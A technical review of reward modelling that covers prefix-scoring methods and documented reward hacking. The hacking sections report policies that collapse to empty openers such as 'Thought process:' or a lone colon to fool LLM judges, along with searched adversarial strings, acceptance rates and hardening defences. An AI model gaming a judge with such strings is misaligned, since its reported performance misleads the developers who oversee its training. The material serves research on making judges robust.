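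Score consistency requires the openings of A and B to have equal scores. B scores higher than the incorrect answer A, so B's opening must score at least as high as A's. But A's opening can also lead to correct answers, and if one of these is more direct than B and scores slightly higher, A's opening must score at least as high as B's. The same argument applies to any two openings if each can lead to an answer that scores higher than some answer the other can lead to. This probably includes most openings that a policy would write.

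To support the rule, Xie and colleagues offer a theorem that a reward model with score consistency guides a search to the answer it scores highest. The proof does not cover ties between prefixes. A reward model that gives every prefix a score of zero satisfies the rule as they define it but gives the search no guidance before the last token. The theorem holds only if the best answer's prefixes score strictly higher than the alternatives at each step.

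The expected final score ranks the openings sensibly and shows where the mistake occurs. A's score would stay near 0.9 until the policy writes "$20", then fall towards zero.

Inherited labels usually rank unfinished answers in the same order as expected final scores, but the two can disagree when a few continuations are disastrous. Suppose one opening leads to an answer scoring 1 in 90% of cases and to dangerous advice scoring −20 in the rest, while another opening always leads to an answer scoring 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, answers with the risky opening win about 66% of comparisons, so inherited labels favour it. Its expected final score is −1.1, so expected scores favour the safe one.

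The expected score of an unfinished answer also depends on which model finishes it and how. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) derives that the expected value is the best prefix score when a search commits to one prefix and draws a single continuation from it. Suppose one opening leads to a score of 3 a fifth of the time and otherwise to 0, while another always leads to 1. The averages are 0.6 and 1, so the second opening is better for a single draw. If the search can sample eight continuations and keep the best, the first opening yields about 2.5 on average and is better.

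Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, accordingly train a reward model to prefer the best extension of a prefix. It scores all the candidate next tokens in one call, which also makes it faster. The optimal policy under a KL penalty requires something between the average and the maximum:

prefix score = β × log(average of exp(final score / β))

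The average is over the starting model's continuations. At β = 0.5, the variable opening gets 2.2. Computing this exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. Giving credit for the best continuation is also riskier when a learned classifier produces the final scores, because the classifier may overrate the continuation it scores highest.

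### SP-PRM: dropping doubtful labels

Xie and colleagues measured how often ordinary reward models rank partial answers in the same order as the full answers. In pairs of chatbot answers, the prefix of the preferred answer scored higher only 57% of the time when prefixes were 5 tokens long, and 60% when they were 50 tokens long.

However, it isn't clear that prefix scores should follow the preference between full answers more closely. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers used as stand-ins for human judges, favoured the prefix of the preferred answer less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. The below-chance figures may come from pairs that begin with the same words, because a tie counts as a disagreement. The ordinary reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length, so their prefix scores don't look arbitrary. They seem to reflect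 how good the fragment looks as a piece of text rather than how the answer will end.

The researchers' method, SP-PRM, keeps inherited labels but tries to remove the misleading ones:

1. It cuts each preference pair at random lengths, five on average.
2. A larger reward model, trained on full answers, scores both prefixes. If it prefers the loser's prefix, SP-PRM discards the pair.
3. Each remaining pair gets a weight of 1/H, where H is the entropy of the larger model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty.
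4. A smaller reward model trains on the weighted pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

In the coat example, the larger model would probably score A's opening higher, so SP-PRM would drop the pair rather than teach the wrong order. A pair's weight rises steeply with its score difference, from 1.4 at a difference of 0.1 to 5.2 at 3 and 25 at 5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are easy for the larger model. RRM and CROME do the opposite and keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Their labels follow from how they construct the pairs, so a disagreement is more likely to be the model's error. An inherited prefix label is much less certain, so a disagreement may well mean that the label is wrong.

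GPT-4 then compared answers from guided search with answers from the unguided policy. Across two policies and six search settings, SP-PRM won or tied more often than the ordinary reward model in 11 of 12 cases. Without the filter and the weights, inherited labels did worse than the ordinary reward model in 11 of 12 cases. In one published example, the unfiltered version produced a recipe in clipped, repetitive phrases. The poor results from inherited labels alone conflict with the gain that Rashid and colleagues found, and the two papers differ in too many respects to identify the cause.

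Better prefix scores can't fully explain SP-PRM's success, because it also improved best-of-64 sampling, which scores only finished answers. With the larger policy, the best-of-64 rate rose from 70.3% to 75.0%. Training improved score consistency for every size of reward model tested, but consistency remained low, above 55% at 5 tokens and up to about 65% at 50 tokens.

### Learning the expected final score

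When a program can check the final answer, sampling several continuations of a prefix and counting the correct ones gives a direct estimate of its expected score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, note that these estimates are noisy. With 16 continuations each, as in their training data, A's opening would get a lower count than B's about 4% of the time and the same count about 6% of the time, even though the true rates are 90% and 70%. They therefore train a process reward model to predict both a success rate and how reliable that prediction is. When the model picked from 16 solutions, this raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the language model it started from.

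Continuations are expensive, and many tasks have no checkable answer. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) avoids sampling by training every prefix of a text to predict the known reward for the whole text. Nikulkov adapts this idea to preference pairs, which come without a known reward, by using the reward model's own score for the full answer as the target. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

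lookahead penalty = sum over prefixes of (score of the prefix − score of the full answer)²

smoothness penalty = sum over prefixes of (score of the prefix − score of the prefix plus the next token)²

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.01 × lookahead penalty + 0.1 × smoothness penalty

The penalties apply to both answers in the pair. They move the score of each prefix towards the expected final score, because an average minimises squared error. If nine of ten answers with the same opening score 1 and the other scores 0, the lookahead penalty is lowest when the opening scores 0.9. The smoothness penalty leads to the same value in steps, moving the score of the last prefix towards that of the full answer, the score of the prefix before it towards that of the last prefix, and so on back to the beginning.

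These are the two standard ways to train a value function, which predicts future reward from the current situation. The Monte Carlo method learns from the eventual outcome, and temporal-difference learning uses the next prediction. An ordinary value model learns from the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning, whereas TCRM learns beforehand from a fixed set of preference pairs.

Both penalties treat the second score as a fixed target, so training changes only the prefix's score. This is meant to protect accuracy on full answers, but accuracy was lower with fixed targets in the published ablation. With only the lookahead penalty at a weight of 0.1, it was 88.3% with fixed targets and 90.8% without them. The results do support the claim that strong penalties are harmful. At a weight of 1, accuracy with fixed targets fell to 72.8%, from 92.6% without a penalty.

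With the small weights above, TCRM greatly improved accuracy on half answers at almost no cost to accuracy on full ones:

| Starting model | Half answers, standard | Half answers, TCRM | Full answers, standard | Full answers, TCRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
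| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

An earlier method, which derives token-level rewards from a DPO-style objective, scored 78.3% on half answers with the 32-billion-parameter model but only 82.6% on full answers.

In one example, the task is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the answer gives 10 instead of 8. A standard reward model's scores jump around from token to token. TCRM's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as later numbers are correct. The recovery makes sense if the final score gives partial credit, since an answer with one wrong number is better than one whose later numbers are also wrong. TCRM also lowers its score when an answer continues to an eleventh number.

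On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, TCRM scored 44.9, slightly above the best earlier method that learned only from final outcomes (43.2). A model of similar size trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5. TCRM scored only 23.7 when it was trained on general preference data instead of mathematics, so prefix scores that work well on chat answers don't necessarily locate errors in reasoning.

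Nikulkov also found that TCRM's scores aren't quite true expected values. When the current score is high, the final score tends to be higher still, so the model doesn't use all the information in the prefix. The score also often jumps sharply at the marker that ends an answer. Some jump is reasonable, because until the marker appears, the policy could still add a mistake or correct one. An expected score allows for these possible changes, so it is the wrong score for a fragment that the policy submits as its final answer. "25% of $40 is $10" is a promising opening but doesn't answer the question, and some developers give such fragments no reward.

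In PPO, a TCRM model can replace the separate value model. Using one frozen model for both rewards and value predictions cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A related version added a small trainable adapter for the value predictions, and a language model judged the resulting policy about as good as one from standard training (33.7% wins against 34.3%). Errors in prefix scores are less dangerous here than in a search, where following a bad prediction changes the answer that gets written. With the settings in this experiment, PPO takes the reward from the full answer and subtracts the value prediction only as a baseline, so a bad prediction makes training noisier but doesn't change which answers it rewards on average.

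### What the first half of an answer reveals

TCRM keeps most of its accuracy above chance when it scores only half of an answer. With the Llama model, it kept 72–82% on the first half, across three data sets. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for reward models trained only on the beginnings of answers. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench by the share of each answer kept for training.

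| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Cutting answers to 40–50% of their length lowered performance by at most two points and sometimes improved it. Shortening the answers did not hurt policies trained with DPO either, although the gain from training on full answers was smaller to begin with. Training on full answers raised the length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on half answers raised it to 25.2%.

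One explanation is that the beginning of an answer largely determines its quality. If an answer misreads the question, refuses a harmless request or picks a hopeless method, it often does so at the start, and the rest follows from that mistake. Quamar and colleagues provide some support, because they changed the openings rather than just observing them. They divided 120 samples among four blocks, giving the first block 64 and the later ones 32, 16 and 8. On prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting Llama-2-7B answers to unguided ones 80.0% of the time, compared with 74.0% for an equal split and 71.9% for the reverse order. The advantage didn't appear with every policy. Harmlessness prompts also favour sampling more at the start, since the first sentence usually settles whether the answer will comply with a dangerous request.

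The other explanation is that the labels favor answers with good openings. A person or language model comparing two long answers may judge them mainly by how they begin, so an answer that starts well would win even if it later went wrong. The SHP data shows that the effect isn't limited to text written by language models, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because the people who supplied the labels could also have judged by the openings.

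Surface features could also produce the result without either explanation. Qi and colleagues keep a fixed share of each answer, so longer answers remain longer after cutting, and headings or a confident tone are visible from the start. Early signs of quality also seem unlikely to explain the gain on the Reasoning part of RewardBench, where accuracy with the RLHFlow data rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when training used only half of each answer. The result of a calculation usually comes at the end. reWordBench showed that the format of the final answer strongly affects scores on the mathematical part of this benchmark, and cutting the training answers removes most of those endings. The gain may therefore come from the classifier not learning a bias about endings.

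A more informative test would use pairs of answers that are identical until the last sentence, where one makes an error. If reward models trained on half answers missed many more of these errors than ordinary reward models did, their good benchmark results would be weak evidence of how they judge complete answers. Qi and colleagues warn that training on cut answers may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value.

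The second half of an answer matters to a developer who intends to optimise against the classifier, even if it rarely decides a comparison in the training data. If a good opening is enough to earn the reward, training the policy will do little to improve its endings. A reward model trained on cut answers also learns nothing about completeness, because the preferred answer in each pair stops early too.

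## Empty and fragmentary answers that earn reward

If a classifier doesn't check whether an answer is complete, a policy can earn the reward by writing only an opening. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were phrases like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

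The run's KL penalty (β = 0.01) was evidently too weak, since the KL divergence surged as the answers became shorter.

### Why an opener can pay better than a solution

The judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response's final answer matches the reference. A YES verdict gives a reward of 1, and a NO gives 0. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?", the reference answer is "102" and the response is "Solution". The response contains no final answer, so the verdict should be NO. It is surprising that the judge can reward such a response, because comparing a response with a known answer seems easier than judging it unaided.

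An opener such as "Thought process:" earns more reward than the policy's real attempts if the judge accepts it more often. If the policy solves 40% of the questions and the judge accepts the opener 67% of the time, the opener earns 0.67 on average and real attempts earn about 0.40. If the judge accepts the opener only 15% of the time, real attempts earn more overall, but the opener still earns more on questions that the policy solves less than 15% of the time.

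*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this kind of error by building flaws into a checker for simple arithmetic tasks. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) summarises the results. With a correct checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker wrongly rewarded "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, and when it rewarded the opener "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that was rewarded only half the time, presumably because genuine attempts came to earn more reward. The damage also depended on how often the policy initially wrote the trigger, so the checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly.

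### How often judges accept these answers

After the collapsed run, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such responses, which they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the complete response to every question in five test sets. The general-purpose judges had explicit instructions that covered this case, which were to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

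On 6,000 questions across many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time. On GSM8K, it accepted a single colon 91% of the time. The table gives each judge's false positive rate over all ten responses and five test sets, along with its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-labeled ordinary responses.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest for one response and test set | VerifyBench accuracy |
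|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o have similar accuracy on VerifyBench, so a developer choosing between them by that measure would miss that Qwen2.5-72B accepts empty phrases more than four times as often. Testing on only one kind of question can also mislead. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on the multi-subject questions but accepted it 57.7% of the time on MATH, a set of competition problems. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

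Other phrases also work. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones with embeddings similar to those of the ten phrases and tried some of them on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." earned reward on half of the GSM8K questions. Small changes in wording still mattered, since "Solution:" earned reward on 36.6% of these questions and "The solution" on 7.6%.

### Larger judges, written reasoning and the missing question

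Larger judges didn't reliably have lower false positive rates. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with people's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict didn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning and took a majority vote over five verdicts. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the average false positive rate on multi-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

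They suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. If the two match, the judge would output YES whatever the policy wrote. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's instructions. The average rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation. Many open-ended answers also can't be judged without the question, so this remedy is mostly limited to mathematics.

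The missing question may also explain an apparent conflict with *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested 13 kinds of deceptive answer to mathematical questions, including single symbols and gibberish, and found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% on average. Its instructions for general-purpose judges seem to have left out the question. Zhao and colleagues also found low acceptance rates for this model in mathematics when they left out the question.

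Huang and colleagues saw a policy learn during training to earn reward by writing a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. Their reward came from rules that compared final answers, and a small language model judged the responses that the rules rejected. Fine-tuning on labelled examples had made this judge more accurate. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell.

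Before fine-tuning, the same judge accepted such symbols nearly as often (23.6%, against 29.5% afterwards), but the policy trained against that version didn't exploit them. Huang and colleagues suggest their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness. A training run without reward hacking is therefore limited evidence that a judge is safe.

A third judge, xVerify, almost never accepted the deceptive answers, and the rewards it gave a policy stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. Unlike the other two, it returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this kind, partly because they have no written reasoning for deceptive text to mislead. But most of the judges that Zhao and colleagues fooled also gave only YES or NO, so xVerify's training probably matters more than its lack of written reasoning.

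### First sentences as negative examples

To correct the failure, Zhao and colleagues added examples of incomplete answers to a judge's training data:

1. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a YES or NO label.
2. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO.
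4. They fine-tuned a language model on all 180,000 examples.

A typical first sentence correctly describes the task, which is to find the mode, median and average of some donations, but contains no part of the answer. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples.

The resulting judges are called Master-RM. Comparing them with an earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, shows how much the new examples contributed, because Multi-sub RM's developers fine-tuned the same language model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples.

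| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Average false positive rate | Highest | VerifyBench | Harder VerifyBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training. The first sentences mainly removed the remaining false acceptances, such as the 11% of cases on NaturalReasoning in which Multi-sub RM accepted "Thought process:". The large gain from ordinary training is surprising because the labels for the 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most easily fooled judges. But that model labels real attempts accurately, and the smaller judge apparently learned from those labels without acquiring the weakness.

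Zhao and colleagues found little sign that adding 20,000 negative examples made the judge too likely to output NO. Master-RM did slightly worse than Multi-sub RM on VerifyBench and better on the harder version. Its agreement with human verdicts on 500 responses was almost the same (0.90 against 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed responses and didn't train a policy against it.

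### When a part should keep the label of the whole

This rule labels the first sentence of a correct solution NO. SURF's crops and the prefixes with inherited labels instead keep the original label, which suits a different kind of judgement.

Keeping the label on a shortened clip works for behaviour such as walking, where the value is spread along the clip. When a judge checks a solution's final answer against a reference, only that answer matters, and cutting off the end removes it. If the first sentences of correct solutions had kept the label YES, the judge would have been trained to accept opening sentences that contain no final answer.

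The score should also depend on whether the policy has finished, since a promising opening like the one in the coat example should earn no reward as a complete answer. A classifier that scores both finished and unfinished answers therefore needs an input that distinguishes them, such as the marker the policy produces when it stops.

Some answers end only because they reach a length limit. The label NO is accurate for these fragments as answers, but it also penalises the reasoning before the cut, which may have been sound. Gupta and Joshi describe such penalties as a source of noise in the reward. They report that leaving these answers out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

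Truncation can also produce wrong negatives. If a question needs only one step, the first sentence may already contain the answer. Half of a good essay or list of recommendations may deserve partial credit, so a graded label like RoboReward's progress score would suit it better than NO.

### Newly found strings

Ten fixed responses are a weak test, for the same reason a fixed list of edits is. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched automatically for short strings that make a judge accept a response with no correct answer. They limited the search to text a language model could plausibly write, since a policy is unlikely to produce random characters.

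In their first test, they replaced the whole answer with one of the new strings. They tried six general-purpose judges on four data sets, and in 22 of the 24 combinations, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. The strings fooled Master-RM on only 2% to 10% of the questions.

These figures count a question as vulnerable if at least one string from a large pool works on it. For example, at least one of 936 strings worked against Llama-3.3-70B on 99.9% of the MATH questions, but the most widely effective string worked on only 33%, and the best ten together on 62%. The rates therefore show on how many questions a policy could find an exploit, rather than how often any one response would succeed. The rates for Master-RM may be too low, because the strings came from searches against other judges.

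The second test was closer to what a policy might do with a question it can't solve. Li and colleagues wrote a wrong answer in a natural phrase, such as "Therefore, 12", and appended a string to it. The strings were far less effective than in the first test, but they still worked on 58% of questions for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, and on 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. They worked on at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. They never worked on Master-RM in 200 questions, so its true rate is probably below 2%. The appended strings may have done worse because a wrong answer, unlike an empty phrase, conflicts with the reference.

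### What policies found in training

In the third test, Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a judge without showing the policy any of the strings. The policy learned from 500 mathematics problems with GRPO. The judge was Qwen3-30B, either in its original form or hardened by fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Half of the examples had correct answers and were labeled YES. The other half were labeled NO and included strings from the search, ordinary wrong answers, and solutions with a string inside them.

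They ran the training ten times with each judge on each of two data sets and counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 answers.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False positives per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
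| Correct answers during training | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The difference between three collapses and none could easily be due to chance, but the hardened judge also gave clearly fewer false positives per run on both data sets. The threshold of 200 is only 2.5% of the answers, so some of the collapsed runs were much milder than the one Zhao and colleagues saw, but others were not. In the worst run on GSM8K, the judge wrongly accepted 5,629 answers.

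Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. In one run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps but was writing nothing by step 170. Hardening the judge reduced the number of accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of forbidden strings.

In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the policy's answers still shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words by the end. Such a policy may be unable to recover, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group get equally low rewards.

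A larger policy exploited the original judge less. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy three times, and the judge wrongly accepted between 96 and 191 answers per run. None of these runs collapsed by the researchers' threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger policy would benefit from hardening the judge.

Training with another judge, General-Verifier, collapsed in all five runs. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, this judge supplied one in its own written reasoning and then accepted the response. About half of the policy's responses earned undeserved rewards this way. Zhao and colleagues suspect a similar mechanism in large judges.

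General-Verifier looked like the most robust judge in the first test, where it accepted the new strings on fewer than 4% of questions. Li and colleagues also found that it almost never accepted the ten original responses, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the MATH questions. The results may differ because Li and colleagues treat the first token a judge produces as its decision, while General-Verifier normally reasons first and decides at the end. The collapses are more consistent with the higher rate that Zhao and colleagues found.

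### Varied negatives and many similar ones

The choice of negative examples made a large difference for one judge, Omni-Judge, which is based on a Llama model. Li and colleagues hardened it with 265 strings found by attacking Llama models. They sorted these strings into nine kinds, such as short ordinary phrases, imitations of the judge's own headings, and markers that separate the speakers in a chat. Two kinds made up 230 of the 265 strings. They then tested the hardened judge with strings found by attacking Qwen and Gemma models.

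| Strings used as negatives | Number | False positive rate on the other strings |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 30.4% |
| All, without balancing the kinds | 265 | 32.3% |
| All, with each kind equally often | 265 | 10.0% |
| The most widely effective | 10 | 98.2% |
| Spread over the nine kinds | 10 | 4.0% |
| Spread over the nine kinds | 20 | 12.5% |
| Spread over the nine kinds as far as possible | 50 | 99.9% |

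When the training examples are unbalanced, a judge can get most of the negatives right by recognising the one or two most common kinds of string. This is a shortcut like those in preference data, and it doesn't help with other kinds. On one data set, 99% of the remaining failures came from strings that imitated the judge's heading for the reference answer, a kind that barely occurred in training. The set of 50 strings was also unbalanced, because the rare kinds ran out and 41 of the strings came from two kinds.

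This explains why some sets of negatives didn't help, but not why two of them made the judge far worse than before. One possible reason is that the examples labelled YES contained correct answers surrounded by untidy text. If the judge learned to reject a few familiar markers and accept other untidy text, unfamiliar strings would pass. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge only once on each of these small sets, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

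Variety had no measurable benefit for the other judges. With Qwen3-30B, hardening lowered the rate from 98.3% to 0.4% without balancing and to 0.6% with it. A third judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B, started at 1.5%, which left little room for improvement. The reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-30B with unbalanced negatives, so it supports hardening but not an added benefit from variety.

Hardened judges also remained vulnerable to new strings. A second search against two ordinary models found 3,954 strings that the first had missed. At least one of these worked on 8.75% to 31% of questions, depending on the judge and how Li and colleagues had hardened it. Omni-Judge with unbalanced negatives again had the highest rate, and balancing the negatives cut it to 12.25%.

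### Filtering the response

A developer could also clean up each response before it reaches the judge, instead of changing the judge. To estimate the effect, Li and colleagues removed from their pool every string with a special symbol, a speaker label, a heading, or a word such as "answer" or "yes". The remaining strings fooled Omni-Judge on 1.4% of questions, down from 30.4%, but still fooled Qwen3-30B on 94.5%, down from 98.3%.

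The strings that worked on Omni-Judge mostly contained chat markers and other formatting that an honest solution doesn't need, so a filter could remove much of the problem. Qwen3-30B also accepts ordinary words, which no filter could delete without damaging honest answers. The word "Okay," with its comma worked on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the data set. When Li and colleagues tried a filter that stripped special markers and tidied the spacing, Qwen3-30B's false positive rate went from 96% to 97%.

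A simple rule can give an empty answer no reward without running the judge, even though filtering can't repair the answer. In the runs with the original Qwen3-30B, this rule would have blocked 88% of the undeserved rewards. The policy might then have learned to output "Okay," instead, so the judge would still need hardening.

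## Training a policy against a hardened classifier

After a developer trains a judge to reject empty answers, the policy may go back to solving problems, or it may find something else the judge overrates. Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to gaps in the training data. Reward models overrate some answers unlike any they have seen, so finding such answers and training on them should let developers optimise a policy for longer before it exploits the scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) consider it hard, if not impossible, to make a reward model free of exploits. They argue that the policy will probably find other errors even after developers correct specific ones, so the defence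 has to continue during training.

The dispute is over whether a fixed reward model can stay reliable on the kinds of outputs that optimisation pushes the policy to produce, which is the standard set in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Adv-RM: training on a learned attack

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write bad answers that a target reward model scores highly. To recognise bad answers without asking people, it uses a second reward model. If the target's score for an answer exceeds its average for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns

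attacker's reward = target's score − λ × second model's score

and otherwise it earns much less. Both scores are in standard deviations, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21, while an answer that scores 2 with both earns −18. Training therefore favours answers that the second model scores very low, as long as the target rates them above average.

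The researchers keep the attacks on which the two models disagree far more than on ordinary answers. They pair each attack with an ordinary answer that scores above average, label the ordinary answer as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data. Then they train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

These labels are based on the assumption that a large disagreement means a bad answer. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so the assumption seems reasonable for extreme cases but not for typical answers. The weak correlation among ordinary answers is also an argument against the common alternative of subtracting the disagreement from the reward throughout policy training.

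Adv-RM found serious errors in leading reward models. Four annotators examined about 50 pairs per model. The attack had fooled Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in 100% of its pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 83% and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 79%. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation. An updated version of the same Skywork model had shown no significant loss under any of the ten fixed edits that Zang and colleagues tried.

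Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies with 8 billion parameters. Policies trained with the hardened reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In the test with a gold reward model, hardening raised peak quality only slightly, so a developer who could stop ordinary training at the right moment would gain little from it. The procedure also tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

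Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The attack also can't find an error that both reward models share. For example, if padding raises both models' scores by the same amount, the attacker loses ten times what it gains.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

A developer can also find the classifier's errors in the policy's own outputs, without using an attacker. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold reward model labelled the better answer, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

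In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The score also stayed positive with a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. Keeping the pairs from all rounds worked best.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every variant tested. Starting each new policy from the original model was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover even with a better reward model. The models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward model, so these results may not carry over to current systems.

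### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and add penalties while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers to 16 prompts. It also sees their scores and whether each answer scored above its group's mean.
2. It looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour and describes it in a sentence or two. It can add one penalty at a time, and needs examples from at least two prompts.
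3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the current list.
4. If none of the sampled answers triggers a penalty any more, the system drops it.

training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The researchers tested Dynalize on two tasks with no checkable answer. In one, the policy wrote a counsellor's replies to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, the policy wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks rated the quality of the counselling from 1 to 6 and of the stories from 0 to 100.

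| Task | Training | Best checkpoint | Average late in training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize prevented most of the later decline and, unlike Adv-RM, also clearly raised the peak. The reward model itself gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties, as one would expect if they were exploiting it.

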